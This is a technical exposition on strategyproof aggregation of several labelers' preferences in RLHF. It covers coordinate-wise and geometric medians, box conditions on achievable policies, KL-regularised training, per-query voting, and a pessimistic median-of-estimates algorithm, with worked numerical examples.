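With an even number of votes, taking the midpoint of the two middle votes is not strategyproof. In *On the Strategyproofness of the Geometric Median*, El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2023) give the example of two voters with ideals 0 and 1. The honest outcome is 0.5, but the voter at 0 can get 0 by reporting −1. Adding one phantom vote removes the problem. The same lie works on reward weights. If two labelers put weights of 1 and −3 on a feature, the midpoint is −1, and the first labeler can make it positive by reporting 5. Kleine Buening and colleagues treat the median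 as one of the reported entries in their proof, so with an even number of labelers the learner has to commit in advance to the lower or the upper of the two middle entries.

### Several dimensions at once

The natural extension is the coordinate-wise median, which takes the median of each coordinate separately. Border and Jordan (1983), in *Straightforward Elections, Unanimity and Phantom Voters*, studied voters whose preferences are separable, meaning that what a voter wants on one coordinate doesn't depend on the others. They proved that any strategyproof rule that also meets a weak unanimity condition splits into one-dimensional rules, each of which depends only on the voters' ideal values for its coordinate. They also found that strategyproofness leads to dictatorship when preferences are not separable, even if all preferences are quadratic.

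Barberà, Gul and Stacchetti described a wider family of rules, called generalised median voter schemes, that can treat voters differently. For each coordinate, these schemes specify which groups of voters can push the outcome past a given value.

Other results assume that each voter wants the outcome as close as possible to their ideal point in straight-line distance. Two voters with the same ideal point then have identical preferences, whereas Border and Jordan's voters could weigh the coordinates differently. Goel and Hann-Caruthers (2020), in *Optimality of the coordinate-wise median mechanism for strategyproof facility location*, summarise two results for an odd number of voters in the plane. Kim and Roush showed that the continuous, anonymous, strategyproof rules are exactly the coordinate-wise medians with phantom votes, for some choice of axes. Peters and colleagues showed that such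 a rule has no phantom votes if it is also Pareto optimal, meaning that no other outcome would be better for someone and worse for nobody.

Jia (2026), in *Strategyproof Aggregation in Euclidean Spaces*, extends this line of work to any number of dimensions. The theorem covers anonymous strategyproof rules that meet three further conditions:

- If all voters report the same point, the rule picks it.
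- If all reports shift by the same amount, so does the outcome.
- No single voter can move the outcome arbitrarily far.

Every such rule picks a fixed rank, such as the second smallest value, along each of a set of perpendicular axes. Jia also proves that, with three or more voters, no anonymous strategyproof rule has a better worst case for total distance than the coordinate-wise median. The median's total distance is never more than about 1.55 times the smallest possible, for any number of voters or dimensions.

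### From the median to the policy

All these theorems assume that a voter wants the aggregate to be close to their own ideal point. A labeler's utility is instead $\theta_i^* \cdot z$, which depends on the policy that the learner derives from the aggregated reward parameter. Hao and Duan assume that labelers want to influence the estimated reward function itself, but Kleine Buening and colleagues consider it more realistic that they care about the policy. The theorems don't settle whether a labeler can gain by misreporting, because the learner's optimisation comes between the report and the outcome.

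The first step is to work out which policy the learner picks. Let $\mu$ be the coordinate-wise median of the reports. The learner maximises $\mu \cdot z$, and because it can set each feature anywhere from −1 to 1 without affecting the rest, it can maximise each term separately:

$$\max_{z \in [-1,1]^d} \sum_{j=1}^{d} \mu_j z_j = \sum_{j=1}^{d} |\mu_j|, \qquad z_j = \begin{cases} +1 & \text{if } \mu_j > 0,\\ -1 & \text{if } \mu_j < 0. \end{cases}$$

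The policy depends only on the sign of each median entry. For example, the medians (0.1, −5) and (7, −0.2) both give *z* = (1, −1). If $\mu_j$ has the same sign as labeler *i*'s true weight on feature *j*, the policy already sets that feature the way labeler *i* wants, and no other report could improve it.

The second step deals with features whose median has the wrong sign for labeler *i*. If labeler *i* has a positive weight on feature *j* but the median is negative, labeler *i*'s entry is above the median. Reporting a different positive number keeps the entry above the median, so the median doesn't change. Reporting a negative number either lowers the median or leaves it unchanged. No report can therefore make the median positive. Kleine Buening and colleagues write that a negative report always lowers the median, which is slightly too strong but doesn't affect the conclusion. The same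 reasoning covers a negative weight and a positive median.

A labeler's utility is the sum of $\theta_{i,j}^* z_j$ over the features. When the labeler is honest, each term is either already at its maximum or one the labeler cannot change, so lying cannot raise the total, whatever the others report. If a median entry is exactly 0, the learner is indifferent about that feature and needs a tie-breaking rule fixed in advance.

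The three labelers of the health assistant had parameters (2, −1), (−0.5, 1) and (0.5, 2). The median is (0.5, 1), so the learner explains everything in full and always advises seeing a doctor, which was the best of the three policies for the group. The features in this example run from 0 to 1 instead of −1 to 1, but the argument is the same. Labeler 1's lie of −4 instead of −1 worked under averaging but has no effect here, because the middle value of −4, 1 and 2 is still 1.

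This does not contradict the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem, because the box restricts how labelers can rank the policies. With two features, the learner chooses among the four corners of a square. A labeler with parameter (3, −1) gets 4 from (1, −1), 2 from (1, 1), −2 from (−1, −1) and −4 from (−1, 1). The signs of the two weights and which is larger in absolute value determine the whole ranking, so apart from ties only 8 of the 24 possible rankings can occur. In the impossibility proof, each action has its own feature. Raising one of these features always lowers another, so they don't form a box.

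### A majority vote on each feature

With an odd number of labelers and no weights of exactly 0, a median is positive when more than half the entries are positive. The rule is therefore a majority vote on each feature, which sets the feature to the end that most labelers prefer. Dietrich and List (2026), in *Collective intelligence through aggregation*, similarly describe the median in general as the only value that one majority considers not too high and another considers not too low.

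The learner would get the same policy by taking the median of the labelers' favourite policies instead of their reward parameters. In a box, labeler *i*'s favourite *z* is the corner whose signs match $\theta_i$, and the coordinate-wise median of those corners is the corner whose sign on each feature is the one most labelers prefer. This makes the rule a median of the kind that Moulin studied, as did Border and Jordan, because a labeler's utility falls steadily as a feature moves away from their preferred end.

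How strongly labelers feel does not affect the vote. If three labelers give a feature weights of 0.1, 0.1 and −10, the vote sets it to 1, even though the weights add up to −9.8. Exaggerating therefore has no effect, but the rule can lose welfare for the same reason.

Ignoring intensity also removes the need to measure it from noisy answers. Multiplying all of a labeler's weights by the same positive number leaves their signs unchanged, so neither how carefully the labeler answers nor the choice of unit affects the vote.

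A labeler who doesn't care about a feature still counts towards the median. If five labelers have weights of 3, 2, 0, 0 and 0, the median is 0 and the tie-break decides, even though every labeler who cares wants the feature higher. The learner could instead count only the labelers with non-zero weights and use a fixed default when they split evenly. That is still a vote between two options, so nobody gains by voting against their preference.

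The developer can use phantom votes to require more than a simple majority. With two phantom votes added in favour of medical advice, the assistant would stop giving it only if all three labelers were against it. The developer could keep a simple majority for the length of explanations, since each feature has its own vote. Counting one labeler's vote twice would also be strategyproof, but no longer anonymous.

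### Deals between labelers

As with VCG payments, labelers can still gain by lying together. For example, three labelers might have parameters (3, −1), (−1, 3) and (−1, −1). Two labelers oppose each feature, so honest reports give *z* = (−1, −1). Labelers 1 and 2 can do better by both reporting (1, 1).

| Reports | Policy *z* | Labeler 1 | Labeler 2 | Labeler 3 | Social welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
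| All honest | (−1, −1) | −2 | −2 | 2 | −0.67 |
| Labelers 1 and 2 report (1, 1) | (1, 1) | 2 | 2 | −2 | 0.67 |
| Only labeler 2 reports (1, 1) | (1, −1) | 4 | −4 | 0 | 0 |

The two labelers trade votes, each giving up the feature they care about less in return for support on the one they care about more. Such trades need at least two features. Moulin showed that with only one feature, the median is strategyproof against groups as well as individuals.

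Average welfare rises here because the trade, unlike the vote, reflects how strongly the two labelers feel. But if labeler 3's parameter were (−10, −10), the same trade would lower average welfare from 5.33 to −5.33.

The last row of the table shows why the agreement is hard to keep. If labeler 2 reports (1, 1) as agreed, labeler 1 gets 4 by answering honestly and only 2 by keeping the agreement. Labeler 2 has the same incentive, so two labelers who can't see each other's answers have good reason to distrust the agreement. This distrust gives no protection when one person controls both sets of answers, for example through two accounts or as the employer of both labelers.

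### The choice of axes

The coordinate-wise median depends on how the developer describes the features. If the developer replaces the two features in the example above with their sum, $z_1 + z_2$, and their difference, $z_1 - z_2$, a labeler's weight on the sum is half the sum of their old weights, and their weight on the difference is half the difference of the old weights. The three parameters become (1, 2), (1, −2) and (−1, 0), which describe exactly the same preferences over the same policies.

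The new median is (1, 0), which rewards only the sum. The learner therefore raises both original features and picks *z* = (1, 1), the opposite of its previous choice.

The new description also lets a labeler gain by lying. The possible values of the sum and the difference don't form a box, because the sum can reach 2 only when the difference is 0. If labeler 3 reports (−1, 2) instead of (−1, 0), the median becomes (1, 2), which is (3, −1) in the original features. The learner then picks *z* = (1, −1), and labeler 3's utility rises from −2 to 0.

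To keep the guarantee, the developer has to take medians along the sides of the box. Rescaling or reversing a single feature preserves the guarantee, but mixing features breaks it. This is a practical difficulty for language models, whose features come from a pre-trained network. Rotating those features and every labeler's parameter together leaves all rewards and choice probabilities unchanged. The developer therefore cannot learn which axes to use from the labelers' comparisons, and has to work that out from what the available policies can do.

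When features are linked, taking the median of the labelers' favourite policies feature by feature may produce an impossible policy. Dietrich and List give an example in which three experts estimate a country's productivity per worker, its number of workers and its GDP. Multiplying the median productivity of €106,000 by the median workforce of 26 million gives a GDP of €2,756 billion, but the median estimate of GDP is €2,900 billion.

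When voters care only about how close the outcome is to their ideal point, the coordinate-wise median is strategyproof along any set of perpendicular axes, so the designer can choose the axes to serve other goals. Goel and Hann-Caruthers cite a finding by Gershkov and colleagues that, for some natural distributions of ideal points, a well-chosen rotation of the axes improves welfare.

### The geometric median

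The geometric median stays the same when the axes are rotated, because it is the point with the smallest total distance to the reported vectors, and rotation doesn't change distances. El-Mhamdi and colleagues describe it as the point where, if each voter pulls towards their own report with the same force, the forces cancel out. One voter can move an average anywhere they like, but even a colluding minority can't do this to the geometric median, which is why it is popular for defending machine learning against malicious participants.

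The geometric median is not strategyproof, however. El-Mhamdi and colleagues measure the gain from lying by dividing the honest outcome's distance from the voter's target by the distance after the lie. Their simplest example has three voters, one of whom is so far to the right that their pull always points right. Three equal pulls cancel only if they are 120 degrees apart, so as the strategic voter changes their report, the median can only slide along one line through the remaining voter's position. At the honest outcome, this line is at 60 degrees to the direction of the strategic voter's target. The point on the line nearest the target is therefore sin 60° ≈ 0.87 times as far from it as the honest outcome is, so the most the voter can gain by lying is a factor of about 1.15.

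El-Mhamdi and colleagues prove that a strategic voter's gain can exceed any fixed factor. In their example, many voters' reports lie almost on a line and the strategic voter's target is in a very precise position. Because the example requires such a specific arrangement, the researchers expect strong incentives to misreport to be rare in practice. If enough other reports are drawn independently from a smooth distribution, the gain is very likely to stay below a factor that depends on the distribution. That factor is larger when the dimensions that divide voters most are also the ones they care about most.

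They also warn of a vicious circle. A strategic voter does best by reporting a vector closer to the dimensions on which the others disagree most. If everyone does this, the reports concentrate more on those dimensions, which strengthens the incentive, until the other dimensions no longer affect the vote.

These results concern voters who want the aggregate to be close to their target, but a labeler can gain even when the aggregate moves further away. In the vote-trading example with the original features, the geometric median of the three labelers' honest reports is about (−0.15, −0.15), and a learner optimising for it picks *z* = (−1, −1). If labeler 1 reports (3, 1) instead of (3, −1), the geometric median moves to about (0.15, 1) and the learner picks *z* = (1, 1). This raises labeler 1's utility from −2 to 2, a gain that required two labelers under the coordinate-wise median. Yet the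 aggregate is now further from labeler 1's true parameter, at a distance of 3.48 instead of 3.27. Labeler 1 has therefore lost by lying according to El-Mhamdi and colleagues' measure, so limiting gains on that measure would not limit what labelers gain from the policy.

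## Checking the policy class and the state distribution in one-step problems

The coordinate-wise median is strategyproof only if the learner can set each feature independently. Kleine Buening and colleagues turn this into an assumption about the policy class $\Pi$ and the context distribution $\rho$. The set of achievable feature expectations,

$$Z = \{\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\rho}[\phi(s,\pi(s))] : \pi \in \Pi\,\},$$

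has to be a box with its sides parallel to the feature axes. They take this to mean that some policy reaches every point of the box. When the learner knows the reports exactly, reaching the corners is enough, because a learner that maximises a weighted sum of features can always do so at a corner.

The health assistant meets the condition because its 16 deterministic policies include one at each corner of the square: (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1).

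The impossibility proof gives each action its own feature, which violates the condition. With three actions, a policy's feature expectation is the list of probabilities with which it plays them. These sum to 1, so the achievable set is a triangle with corners (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). The smallest box around that triangle is a cube, and the triangle contains only three of its eight corners. With *m* actions, the achievable set is a simplex, which contains *m* of the box's 2$^m$ corners. The impossibility theorem requires that labelers be able to rank the corners of the achievable set in any order, which is possible for a simplex but not for a box.

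### Which contexts produce a box

Suppose there are finitely many contexts and $\Pi$ contains every stochastic policy. The learner can then choose separately in each context, so the best achievable value of $w \cdot z$, for any vector of weights *w*, is an average of separate maxima:

$$\max_{z\in Z} w\cdot z = \sum_s \rho(s)\,\max_a\, w\cdot\phi(s,a).$$

Let $l_{s,j}$ and $u_{s,j}$ be the lowest and highest values of feature *j* among the actions in context *s*. No action can do better than having every feature at its preferred end, so

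$$\max_a w\cdot\phi(s,a) \;\le\; \sum_j \max(w_j l_{s,j},\, w_j u_{s,j}).$$

The two sides are equal for every *w* exactly when the features available in that context, from single actions or mixtures of them, form a box. Averaging the right-hand side over contexts gives the same formula for the smallest box around *Z*. The average of the left-hand side can equal this bound for every *w* only if the two sides are equal in every context with positive probability. *Z* is therefore a box if and only if the features available in each such context form a box, which may be a single segment or point.

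A context with two actions passes if the actions differ in at most one feature. Controlling two features in the same context requires at least four actions, and controlling ten requires at least 1,024. It is easier to control each feature in separate contexts. Suppose the health assistant always leaves the advice out of routine answers and always gives a full explanation in urgent ones. It then chooses only how much to explain in routine answers and whether to include the advice in urgent ones. If three quarters of questions are routine, explanation can average from 0.25 to 1 and advice from 0 to 0.25, in any combination.

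Changing the probabilities of the contexts resizes this box, but it remains a box. If urgent questions became twice as common, the range for advice would double and the median would remain strategyproof. A new kind of question, no matter how rare, could break the condition.

A rare violation has a limited effect, because the learner optimises each context separately and nobody can gain by lying in contexts that form a box. A labeler's total gain is therefore at most the sum, over the contexts that don't form a box, of the context's probability times the difference between the labeler's best and worst rewards there. Suppose urgent answers have room for either a full explanation or the advice, but not both. Labeler 1, with parameter (2, −1), gets 2 from an explanation, −1 from the advice and 0 from neither. Labeler 1 can then gain at most 0.75 by lying if a quarter of questions are urgent,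 and at most 0.03 if one in a hundred is.

### Testing the condition

The same inequality gives a test. The developer first finds the lowest and highest achievable average of each feature, $l_j$ and $u_j$, then chooses a vector of weights *w* and checks whether

$$\max_{\pi\in\Pi} w\cdot z_\pi = \sum_j \max(w_j l_j,\, w_j u_j).$$

If no weight is zero, only one corner of the box attains the right-hand side, so equality means the learner can reach that corner. Testing one direction for each combination of signs therefore checks every corner. This test also works for restricted policy classes, where checking each context separately would not work.

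Suppose a learner has only two actions in every context, *a* with features (1/2, 1/2) and *b* with features (3/4, 0). The first feature ranges from 1/2 to 3/4 and the second from 0 to 1/2.

| Weights *w* | Best achievable *w · z* | Value at the corner of the box | Reached? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1 | 5/4 | No |
| (1, −1) | 3/4 | 3/4 | Yes, by *b* |
| (−1, 1) | 0 | 0 | Yes, by *a* |
| (−1, −1) | −3/4 | −1/2 | No |

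A developer who happened to try only the two middle rows would wrongly conclude that the condition held.

The number of corners doubles with each feature, from four with two features to more than a million with 20. With many features the developer can only sample directions, which can reveal a violation but cannot rule one out. The developer must also find the best policy for each direction. That is easy with a short list of candidate answers, but for a language model that writes freely it takes another training run. The run may not find the true maximum, so an apparent violation could be a failure of training.

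### A gain that more data does not remove

Three labelers share the learner, which chooses between actions *a* and *b*. Their true parameters are (1, 0.4), (0.5, 0) and (0.6, 1), so the median is (0.6, 0.4). At that median, *a* has value 0.50 and *b* has value 0.45, so the learner picks *a*. If labeler 1 reports (1, 0), the median becomes (0.6, 0), the value of *a* falls to 0.30 and the learner picks *b*.

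| | Utility from *a* | Utility from *b* |
|---|---|---|
| Labeler 1 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| Labeler 2 | 0.25 | 0.375 |
| Labeler 3 | 0.80 | 0.45 |
| Social welfare | 0.583 | 0.525 |

Labeler 1 gains 0.05 and average welfare falls by 0.058. Because the only way to get more of the second feature is to give up some of the first, the sizes of the median weights matter as well as their signs. Labeler 1 values the second feature and doesn't have to deny it, since any reported weight below 0.3 is enough.

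The example assumes that the learner knows every report exactly, so collecting more comparisons would not help. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove a bound on the gain from lying that shrinks towards zero as the data grow. Without the box condition, this bound would eventually fall below 0.05 and be false. Stochastic policies don't help either, because a learner maximising a weighted sum never does better with a mixture of *a* and *b* than with the better of the two actions.

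The algorithm still computes a median and returns a policy, so running it does not reveal the problem. Likewise, *Safe manipulation of tops-only voting rules* (2026) notes that generalised median voter schemes remain well defined when voters may have any preference with a unique favourite, but are no longer strategyproof.

### Regularised training

A labeler can gain even when the box condition holds, if the learner has a reason to stop short of the corners. Suppose there is one feature, which can take any value from −1 to 1, and the learner maximises

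$$\mu z - \tfrac{1}{2}z^2,$$

where $\mu$ is the median report. The best choice is $z = \mu$, so the outcome now depends on the size of the median as well as its sign.

Let the labelers' weights be 0.2, 0.4 and −0.3. The median of the truthful reports is 0.2. If the first labeler reports 0.4, the median and the outcome both rise to 0.4. With utility 0.2*z*, that labeler gains 0.08 − 0.04 = 0.04. Reporting more than 0.4 does not increase the gain, because the second labeler's report then becomes the median.

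The lie doesn't benefit the first labeler if their utility also includes the penalty. Their utility is then $0.2z - z^2/2$, which is 0.02 at *z* = 0.2 and 0 at *z* = 0.4. Preferences are now single-peaked around each labeler's own weight, so Moulin's result applies. With a linear utility, the first labeler's favourite outcome is 1, so an honest report of 0.2 is lower than the outcome they want.

RLHF normally includes a penalty of this kind. The learner maximises expected reward minus $\beta$ times the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of a reference policy, usually the model before this stage of training. The solution is

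$$\pi(a\mid s) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)\, e^{\mu\cdot\phi(s,a)/\beta}.$$

If there are two answers, with features 1 and −1, and the reference policy picks each half the time, then $z = \tanh(\mu/\beta)$. With $\beta = 1$, the first labeler's lie raises $z$ from 0.197 to 0.380, almost the same change as in the quadratic example. With $\beta = 0.05$, the honest outcome is 0.999 and the labeler gains only about 0.0001 by lying. When the penalty is weak, a labeler can therefore gain little by lying unless the median is close to zero.

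Even with a strong penalty, one labeler can move the median only as far as the next report, which is a short distance in a large group whose weights lie close together. Several labelers who exaggerate in the same direction can move it further.

Kleine Buening and colleagues leave out the KL penalty when they show that MaxMin-RLHF is manipulable, on the grounds that it would only complicate the notation. That is reasonable for a counterexample, which still holds if the penalty is weak enough. Their own algorithm also has no KL penalty, so their guarantee does not cover a developer who adds one. Whether this should worry the developer depends on the penalty's purpose. Labelers probably also want a penalty that keeps the text readable, but they have no reason to care about one that only makes training stable.

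When labelers do share the penalty, the median stays strategyproof with several features if each context controls only one feature, because the KL penalty then splits into a separate term for each. If one answer affects several features, the penalty may link them, in which case the argument no longer works.

### Restricted policy classes

Developers also restrict policies directly. Some restrictions are harmless. If the health assistant may advise seeing a doctor in at most half of its answers, stochastic policies still reach every point of a smaller rectangle. A limit on explanation and advice combined is not harmless, because it cuts off the corner where both are high. A model too small to treat different contexts differently may link features in ways that are harder to see. Kleine Buening and colleagues leave parameterised and otherwise restricted policy classes to future work.

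A round set is the opposite extreme from a box. Suppose there are two features, the feature map scales every answer's vector to length 1, and each context has an answer in every direction. The achievable set is then a disc of radius 1, and the learner picks the point on its edge in the direction of the median. Let the labelers' parameters be (1, 1), (3, 0) and (3, 4). The median is (3, 1), so the learner picks (0.95, 0.32), which is worth 1.26 to labeler 1. As under averaging, labeler 1 can gain by exaggerating one weight. If it reports (1, 3), the median becomes (3, 3) and the learner picks (0.71, 0.71), labeler 1's favourite policy, which is worth 1.41 to it.

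No other way of combining the reports into one reward parameter would solve this. In *Strategy-proof choice on strictly convex frontiers*, Chen and Wang (2026) study participants with linear utilities who choose a point on the boundary of a strictly convex set (one whose boundary contains no straight segment). They prove that a deterministic rule can be strategyproof and respect unanimous agreement only if it always picks the same participant's favourite point. A learner that optimises a single non-zero reward parameter always chooses a boundary point, so on a disc or a ball this result applies however the learner calculates the parameter.

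Chen and Wang's theorem does not apply if the rule can choose interior points. They show that the learner can then take a fixed weighted average of the labelers' favourite points. Lying does not help a labeler, because it only replaces their favourite point in the average with one they like no better. In RLHF, this amounts to a random dictatorship with those weights as probabilities.

### Voting on each query

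Wojtowicz and colleagues describe a wider family of rules that needs no box. They assume that the deployed system always chooses between two answers. A query *q* is a context together with its two answers, and $\alpha_q$ is the difference between the answers' feature vectors. For each query the rule looks only at which answer each labeler prefers, given by the sign of $\alpha_q \cdot \theta_i$, and combines these votes into a number $f_q$ between −1 and 1. At 1 the system always gives the first answer, at −1 it always gives the second, and at 0 it tosses a coin. Measured against tossing a coin on every query, labeler *i*'s utility is

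$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_q P(q)\, f_q\,(\alpha_q\cdot\theta_i),$$

where $P(q)$ is the probability of the query in use.

They prove that such a rule is strategyproof if an extra vote for an answer never makes the system less likely to give it. The rule also gives a group with identical preferences its best policy if a unanimous vote always wins. The proof resembles the argument for the median in a box, with queries in place of features. Utility is a sum with one term per query, and labeler *i* affects each term only through their vote on that query. Voting for the answer they prefer on each query makes every term as large as they can make it. An honest report of $\theta_i$ casts all of these votes, so no other report can do better.

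Majority vote belongs to this family. In the example with actions *a* and *b*, labelers 1 and 2 prefer *b* and labeler 3 prefers *a*, so the system picks *b*. Labeler 1 gets 0.75 without lying. Average welfare is 0.525, the same as under the median when labeler 1 lies successfully. The median would achieve 0.583 if everyone were honest.

The set of achievable feature expectations in this model is a zonotope, a shape formed by adding line segments. Each query contributes one segment, in the direction of $\alpha_q$. The zonotope is a box only if the two answers to every query differ in at most one feature. In that case, voting query by query gives the same result as the coordinate-wise median, apart from ties. When answers differ in several features, as most pairs of texts do, only voting query by query keeps its guarantee. It also avoids the problem of choosing axes, because votes don't depend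 on them.

The median was already a vote of this kind. Jennings and colleagues show that every strategyproof rule for single-peaked preferences on a line is equivalent to a set of yes-or-no votes, one for each possible value, on whether the outcome should exceed it. To set the typical length of an answer, labelers would vote on whether it should exceed 100 words, then 101, and so on.

Majority votes on different queries can contradict one another. Suppose there are three answers, A, B and C, each pair appears equally often, and each labeler assigns rewards of 2, 1 and 0 to their first, second and third choices. Labeler 1 ranks the answers A, B, C, labeler 2 ranks them B, C, A, and labeler 3 ranks them C, A, B. The majority prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. No single reward function is consistent with all three majorities, so a learner that optimises one reward could not reproduce the votes.

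It could still give every labeler the same utility. In this example each answer wins one of its two contests, so the system gives A, B and C equally often, as it would by tossing a coin each time. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that a single stochastic model can produce any feature expectation in the interior of the zonotope. Points on the boundary require ever larger parameters, so a model with bounded parameters can only approach them. When the model follows the best weights for the group, scaled up by $\nu$, it loses at most a share $2e^{-\nu m}$ of welfare, where $m$ is the smallest non-zero reward gap on any query. At $\nu m = 5$ that is 1.3 per cent.

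The restriction to two answers is essential. Suppose the system chooses among A, B and C by holding a vote between A and B, then one between the winner and C. With the same three labelers, A beats B and then loses to C, labeler 1's least favourite. If labeler 1 pretends to rank B first, B beats A and then C, which raises labeler 1's reward from 0 to 1. A developer can avoid this by fixing two candidates for each prompt before collecting any reports, but the system then cannot give a third answer that everyone would prefer.

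### Ordinary RLHF as a vote

Pooled RLHF approaches a vote count as labelers become more consistent, because training makes the model's choices on the training queries match the average feature difference of the labelers' choices. Wojtowicz and colleagues use this match to show that, if deployment queries follow the training distribution, everyone gets the same utility as if the system copied the answer of a labeler chosen at random for each query.

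In the deterministic limit, where labelers always choose the answer they prefer, $f_q$ is the average vote on the query, weighted by each labeler's share of the labels. A 60 to 40 split produces the more popular answer 60 per cent of the time, whereas a majority vote would always produce it. If each labeler's share is the same on every query, the result is equivalent to a random dictatorship that picks each labeler with probability equal to their share.

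When labelers are noisy, they again gain by exaggerating. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that, with fixed shares, reporting a larger multiple of $\theta$ is always better, so no report is best. They also bound the distance between the trained system and the random dictatorship. Each labeler's contribution to the bound is proportional to $e^{-m}$, where *m* is now that labeler's smallest reward gap on any query. A gap of 3 gives a factor of 0.05, but a gap of 0.1 gives 0.90. One query on which a labeler is nearly indifferent is enough to make the bound uninformative, although the true distance may still be small if such queries are rare.

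### Results on four preference datasets

Wojtowicz and colleagues fitted a linear reward to each person's choices in four datasets. They then calculated how much lower average welfare would be under a random dictatorship with equal probabilities than under the policy that is best for the group.

| Dataset | What people chose between | Features | Average majority margin | Welfare lost by random dictatorship |
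|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney allocation | Patients | 5 | 0.66 | 15.7% |
| Community Alignment | Language model responses | 15 | 0.60 | 26.0% |
| 412 Food Rescue | Recipients of donated food | 7 | 0.52 | 31.0% |
| Moral Machine | Groups of characters in trolley problems | 20 | 0.41 | 41.8% |

The majority margin is the difference between the shares of people who prefer each answer, averaged over queries. A margin of 0.66 corresponds to an 83 to 17 split, and 0.41 to roughly 70 to 30. The loss grows as the margin falls.

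These losses don't estimate what a majority vote would lose, because a random dictatorship gives the minority's answer in proportion to the minority's size, while a majority vote never gives it. A majority vote loses welfare only on queries where the minority cares more strongly than the majority. The researchers found that people in the kidney and food datasets mostly agreed on which direction each feature should count but differed on how much. People in the other two datasets often disagreed about the direction as well.

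In practice a system has to predict votes, because no labeler can vote on every query it will meet. The researchers tested their fitted rewards on held-out choices. The linear model predicted 87.8 per cent of them correctly for kidney allocation, 79.5 per cent for food rescue, 74.5 per cent for Community Alignment and 60.1 per cent for Moral Machine. Kidney respondents contradicted themselves on 6.9 per cent of repeated questions, so no model of an individual could have scored above about 93 per cent on those. Adding squared features raised accuracy to 89.1 per cent for kidney allocation but lowered it for Moral Machine.

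Independent errors partly cancel when thousands of people vote, so a majority can be right even if each prediction is unreliable. This cancelling helps much less in a group of ten. Wrong predictions also weaken the incentive to be honest. The theorem assumes that a labeler's true $\theta$ produces the vote they want on every query. This may fail if the features leave out something the labeler cares about. The labeler may then gain by answering so that the fitted $\theta$ is right on the queries that matter most to them and wrong on the others.

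## Estimating each labeler's reward and choosing the policy cautiously

The coordinate-wise median makes honesty optimal when the learner knows every reported parameter. In practice the learner has to estimate the parameters from a limited number of noisy answers, and a small error can change the sign of a median. Kleine Buening and colleagues allow for such errors in an algorithm called Pessimistic Median of MLEs, where MLE stands for maximum likelihood estimate. For a contextual bandit it has five steps:

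1. Compute the maximum likelihood estimate of each labeler's parameter from that labeler's own comparisons.
2. Build a confidence set around each estimate, containing the parameters that remain plausible.
3. Take one parameter from each labeler's set and compute their coordinate-wise median. Do this for every possible combination.
4. Give each policy the lowest value that it has under any of these medians.
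5. Return the policy whose lowest value is highest.

### From answers to estimates

For labeler *i*'s comparison number *t*, let $x_{i,t}$ be the feature vector of the first answer minus that of the second. Let $y_{i,t}$ be 1 if the labeler picks the first answer and −1 otherwise. The estimate $\hat\theta_i$ is the parameter that maximises the log-likelihood

$$\ell_i(\theta) = \sum_{t=1}^{n} \log \sigma\big(y_{i,t}\;\theta\cdot x_{i,t}\big),$$

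where $\sigma$ is the logistic function from the Bradley-Terry-Luce model. This is ordinary logistic regression without an intercept. The function is concave, so standard software finds the maximum quickly.

If there is only one feature, and the two answers in each pair always differ by 1 on it, the estimate is $\hat\theta = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, where *p* is the share of comparisons in which the labeler picks the answer with more of the feature. Suppose three labelers each answer 1,000 such comparisons and pick that answer 574, 525 and 401 times. Their estimates are 0.3, 0.1 and −0.4.

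The formula gives no finite estimate for a labeler who picks the same side every time, because the likelihood keeps rising as the weight grows. Kleine Buening and colleagues assume that no true parameter is longer than *B*, so a developer can cap the estimate's length at *B*.

### How wrong an estimate can be

The accuracy of an estimate depends on which pairs the labeler saw. The covariance matrix of the feature differences summarises this:

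$$\Sigma_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} x_{i,t}\,x_{i,t}^{\top}.$$

Each diagonal entry is the average squared difference in one feature. Each off-diagonal entry shows how far two features tend to differ together. The confidence set is then

$$C_i = \Big\{\theta : \sqrt{(\theta-\hat\theta_i)^{\top}\Sigma_i\,(\theta-\hat\theta_i)} \le f\Big\}, \qquad f \approx \sqrt{\frac{d+\log(k/\delta)}{n}}.$$

The square root on the left is the typical (root-mean-square) difference between the reward gaps under $\theta$ and $\hat\theta_i$ on the labeler's own pairs. The set therefore contains every parameter that nearly matches the estimate on those pairs. It is an ellipsoid, short in directions where the pairs provide a lot of information and long in the others.

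In the formula for the radius *f*, *d* is the number of features and $\delta$ is the probability that at least one of the *k* sets does not contain the parameter that produced the answers. Halving the radius takes four times as many comparisons. Adding labelers barely changes the radius, because *k* enters only through a logarithm.

The "≈" hides a constant that can be large. In the proof, the radius also contains a factor of $1/\gamma$, where

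$$\gamma = \frac{1}{2+e^{-LB}+e^{LB}}$$

and *L* is the greatest length of a feature vector. This $\gamma$ is the slope of the logistic curve at a reward gap of *LB*. When the gap is that large, the labeler picks the same answer almost every time, so further answers reveal little about its exact size. The factor is about 5 if *LB* = 1 and about 150 if *LB* = 5. Keeping the same guaranteed radius in the second case would take almost 900 times as many comparisons.

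A developer who used the usual normal approximation instead could choose a much smaller radius. For the three labelers above, a radius of 0.15 gives a probability of about 95 per cent that all three intervals contain the true weights. The formula with a constant of 1 would give a radius of 0.07, which is too small for this.

### The worst-case median

With one feature, each confidence set is an interval. The possible medians range from the median of the three lower endpoints to the median of the three upper endpoints, here from −0.05 to 0.25.

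| | Honest answers | Labeler 2 exaggerates |
|---|---|---|
| Labeler 1 | 0.15 to 0.45 | 0.15 to 0.45 |
| Labeler 2 | −0.05 to 0.25 | 0.35 to 0.65 |
| Labeler 3 | −0.55 to −0.25 | −0.55 to −0.25 |
| Possible medians | −0.05 to 0.25 | 0.15 to 0.45 |
| Chosen policy | *z* = 0 | *z* = 1 |

Suppose the learner can set the feature anywhere from −1 to 1. If everyone is honest, *z* = 1 could be worth as little as −0.05 and *z* = −1 as little as −0.25. Every setting except *z* = 0 has a negative worst case, so the learner picks *z* = 0, even though its best estimate of the median is 0.1.

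This rule is called pessimism. Without it, a learner tends to pick policies that look good only because their estimated value is too high. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization For Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (2026) describes this problem in language models, where the estimated reward keeps rising after the true quality has started to fall. It also objects that pessimistic methods can be too cautious and require a lot of computation. In the example, caution makes labelers 1 and 2 lose everything they would have gained from *z* = 1.

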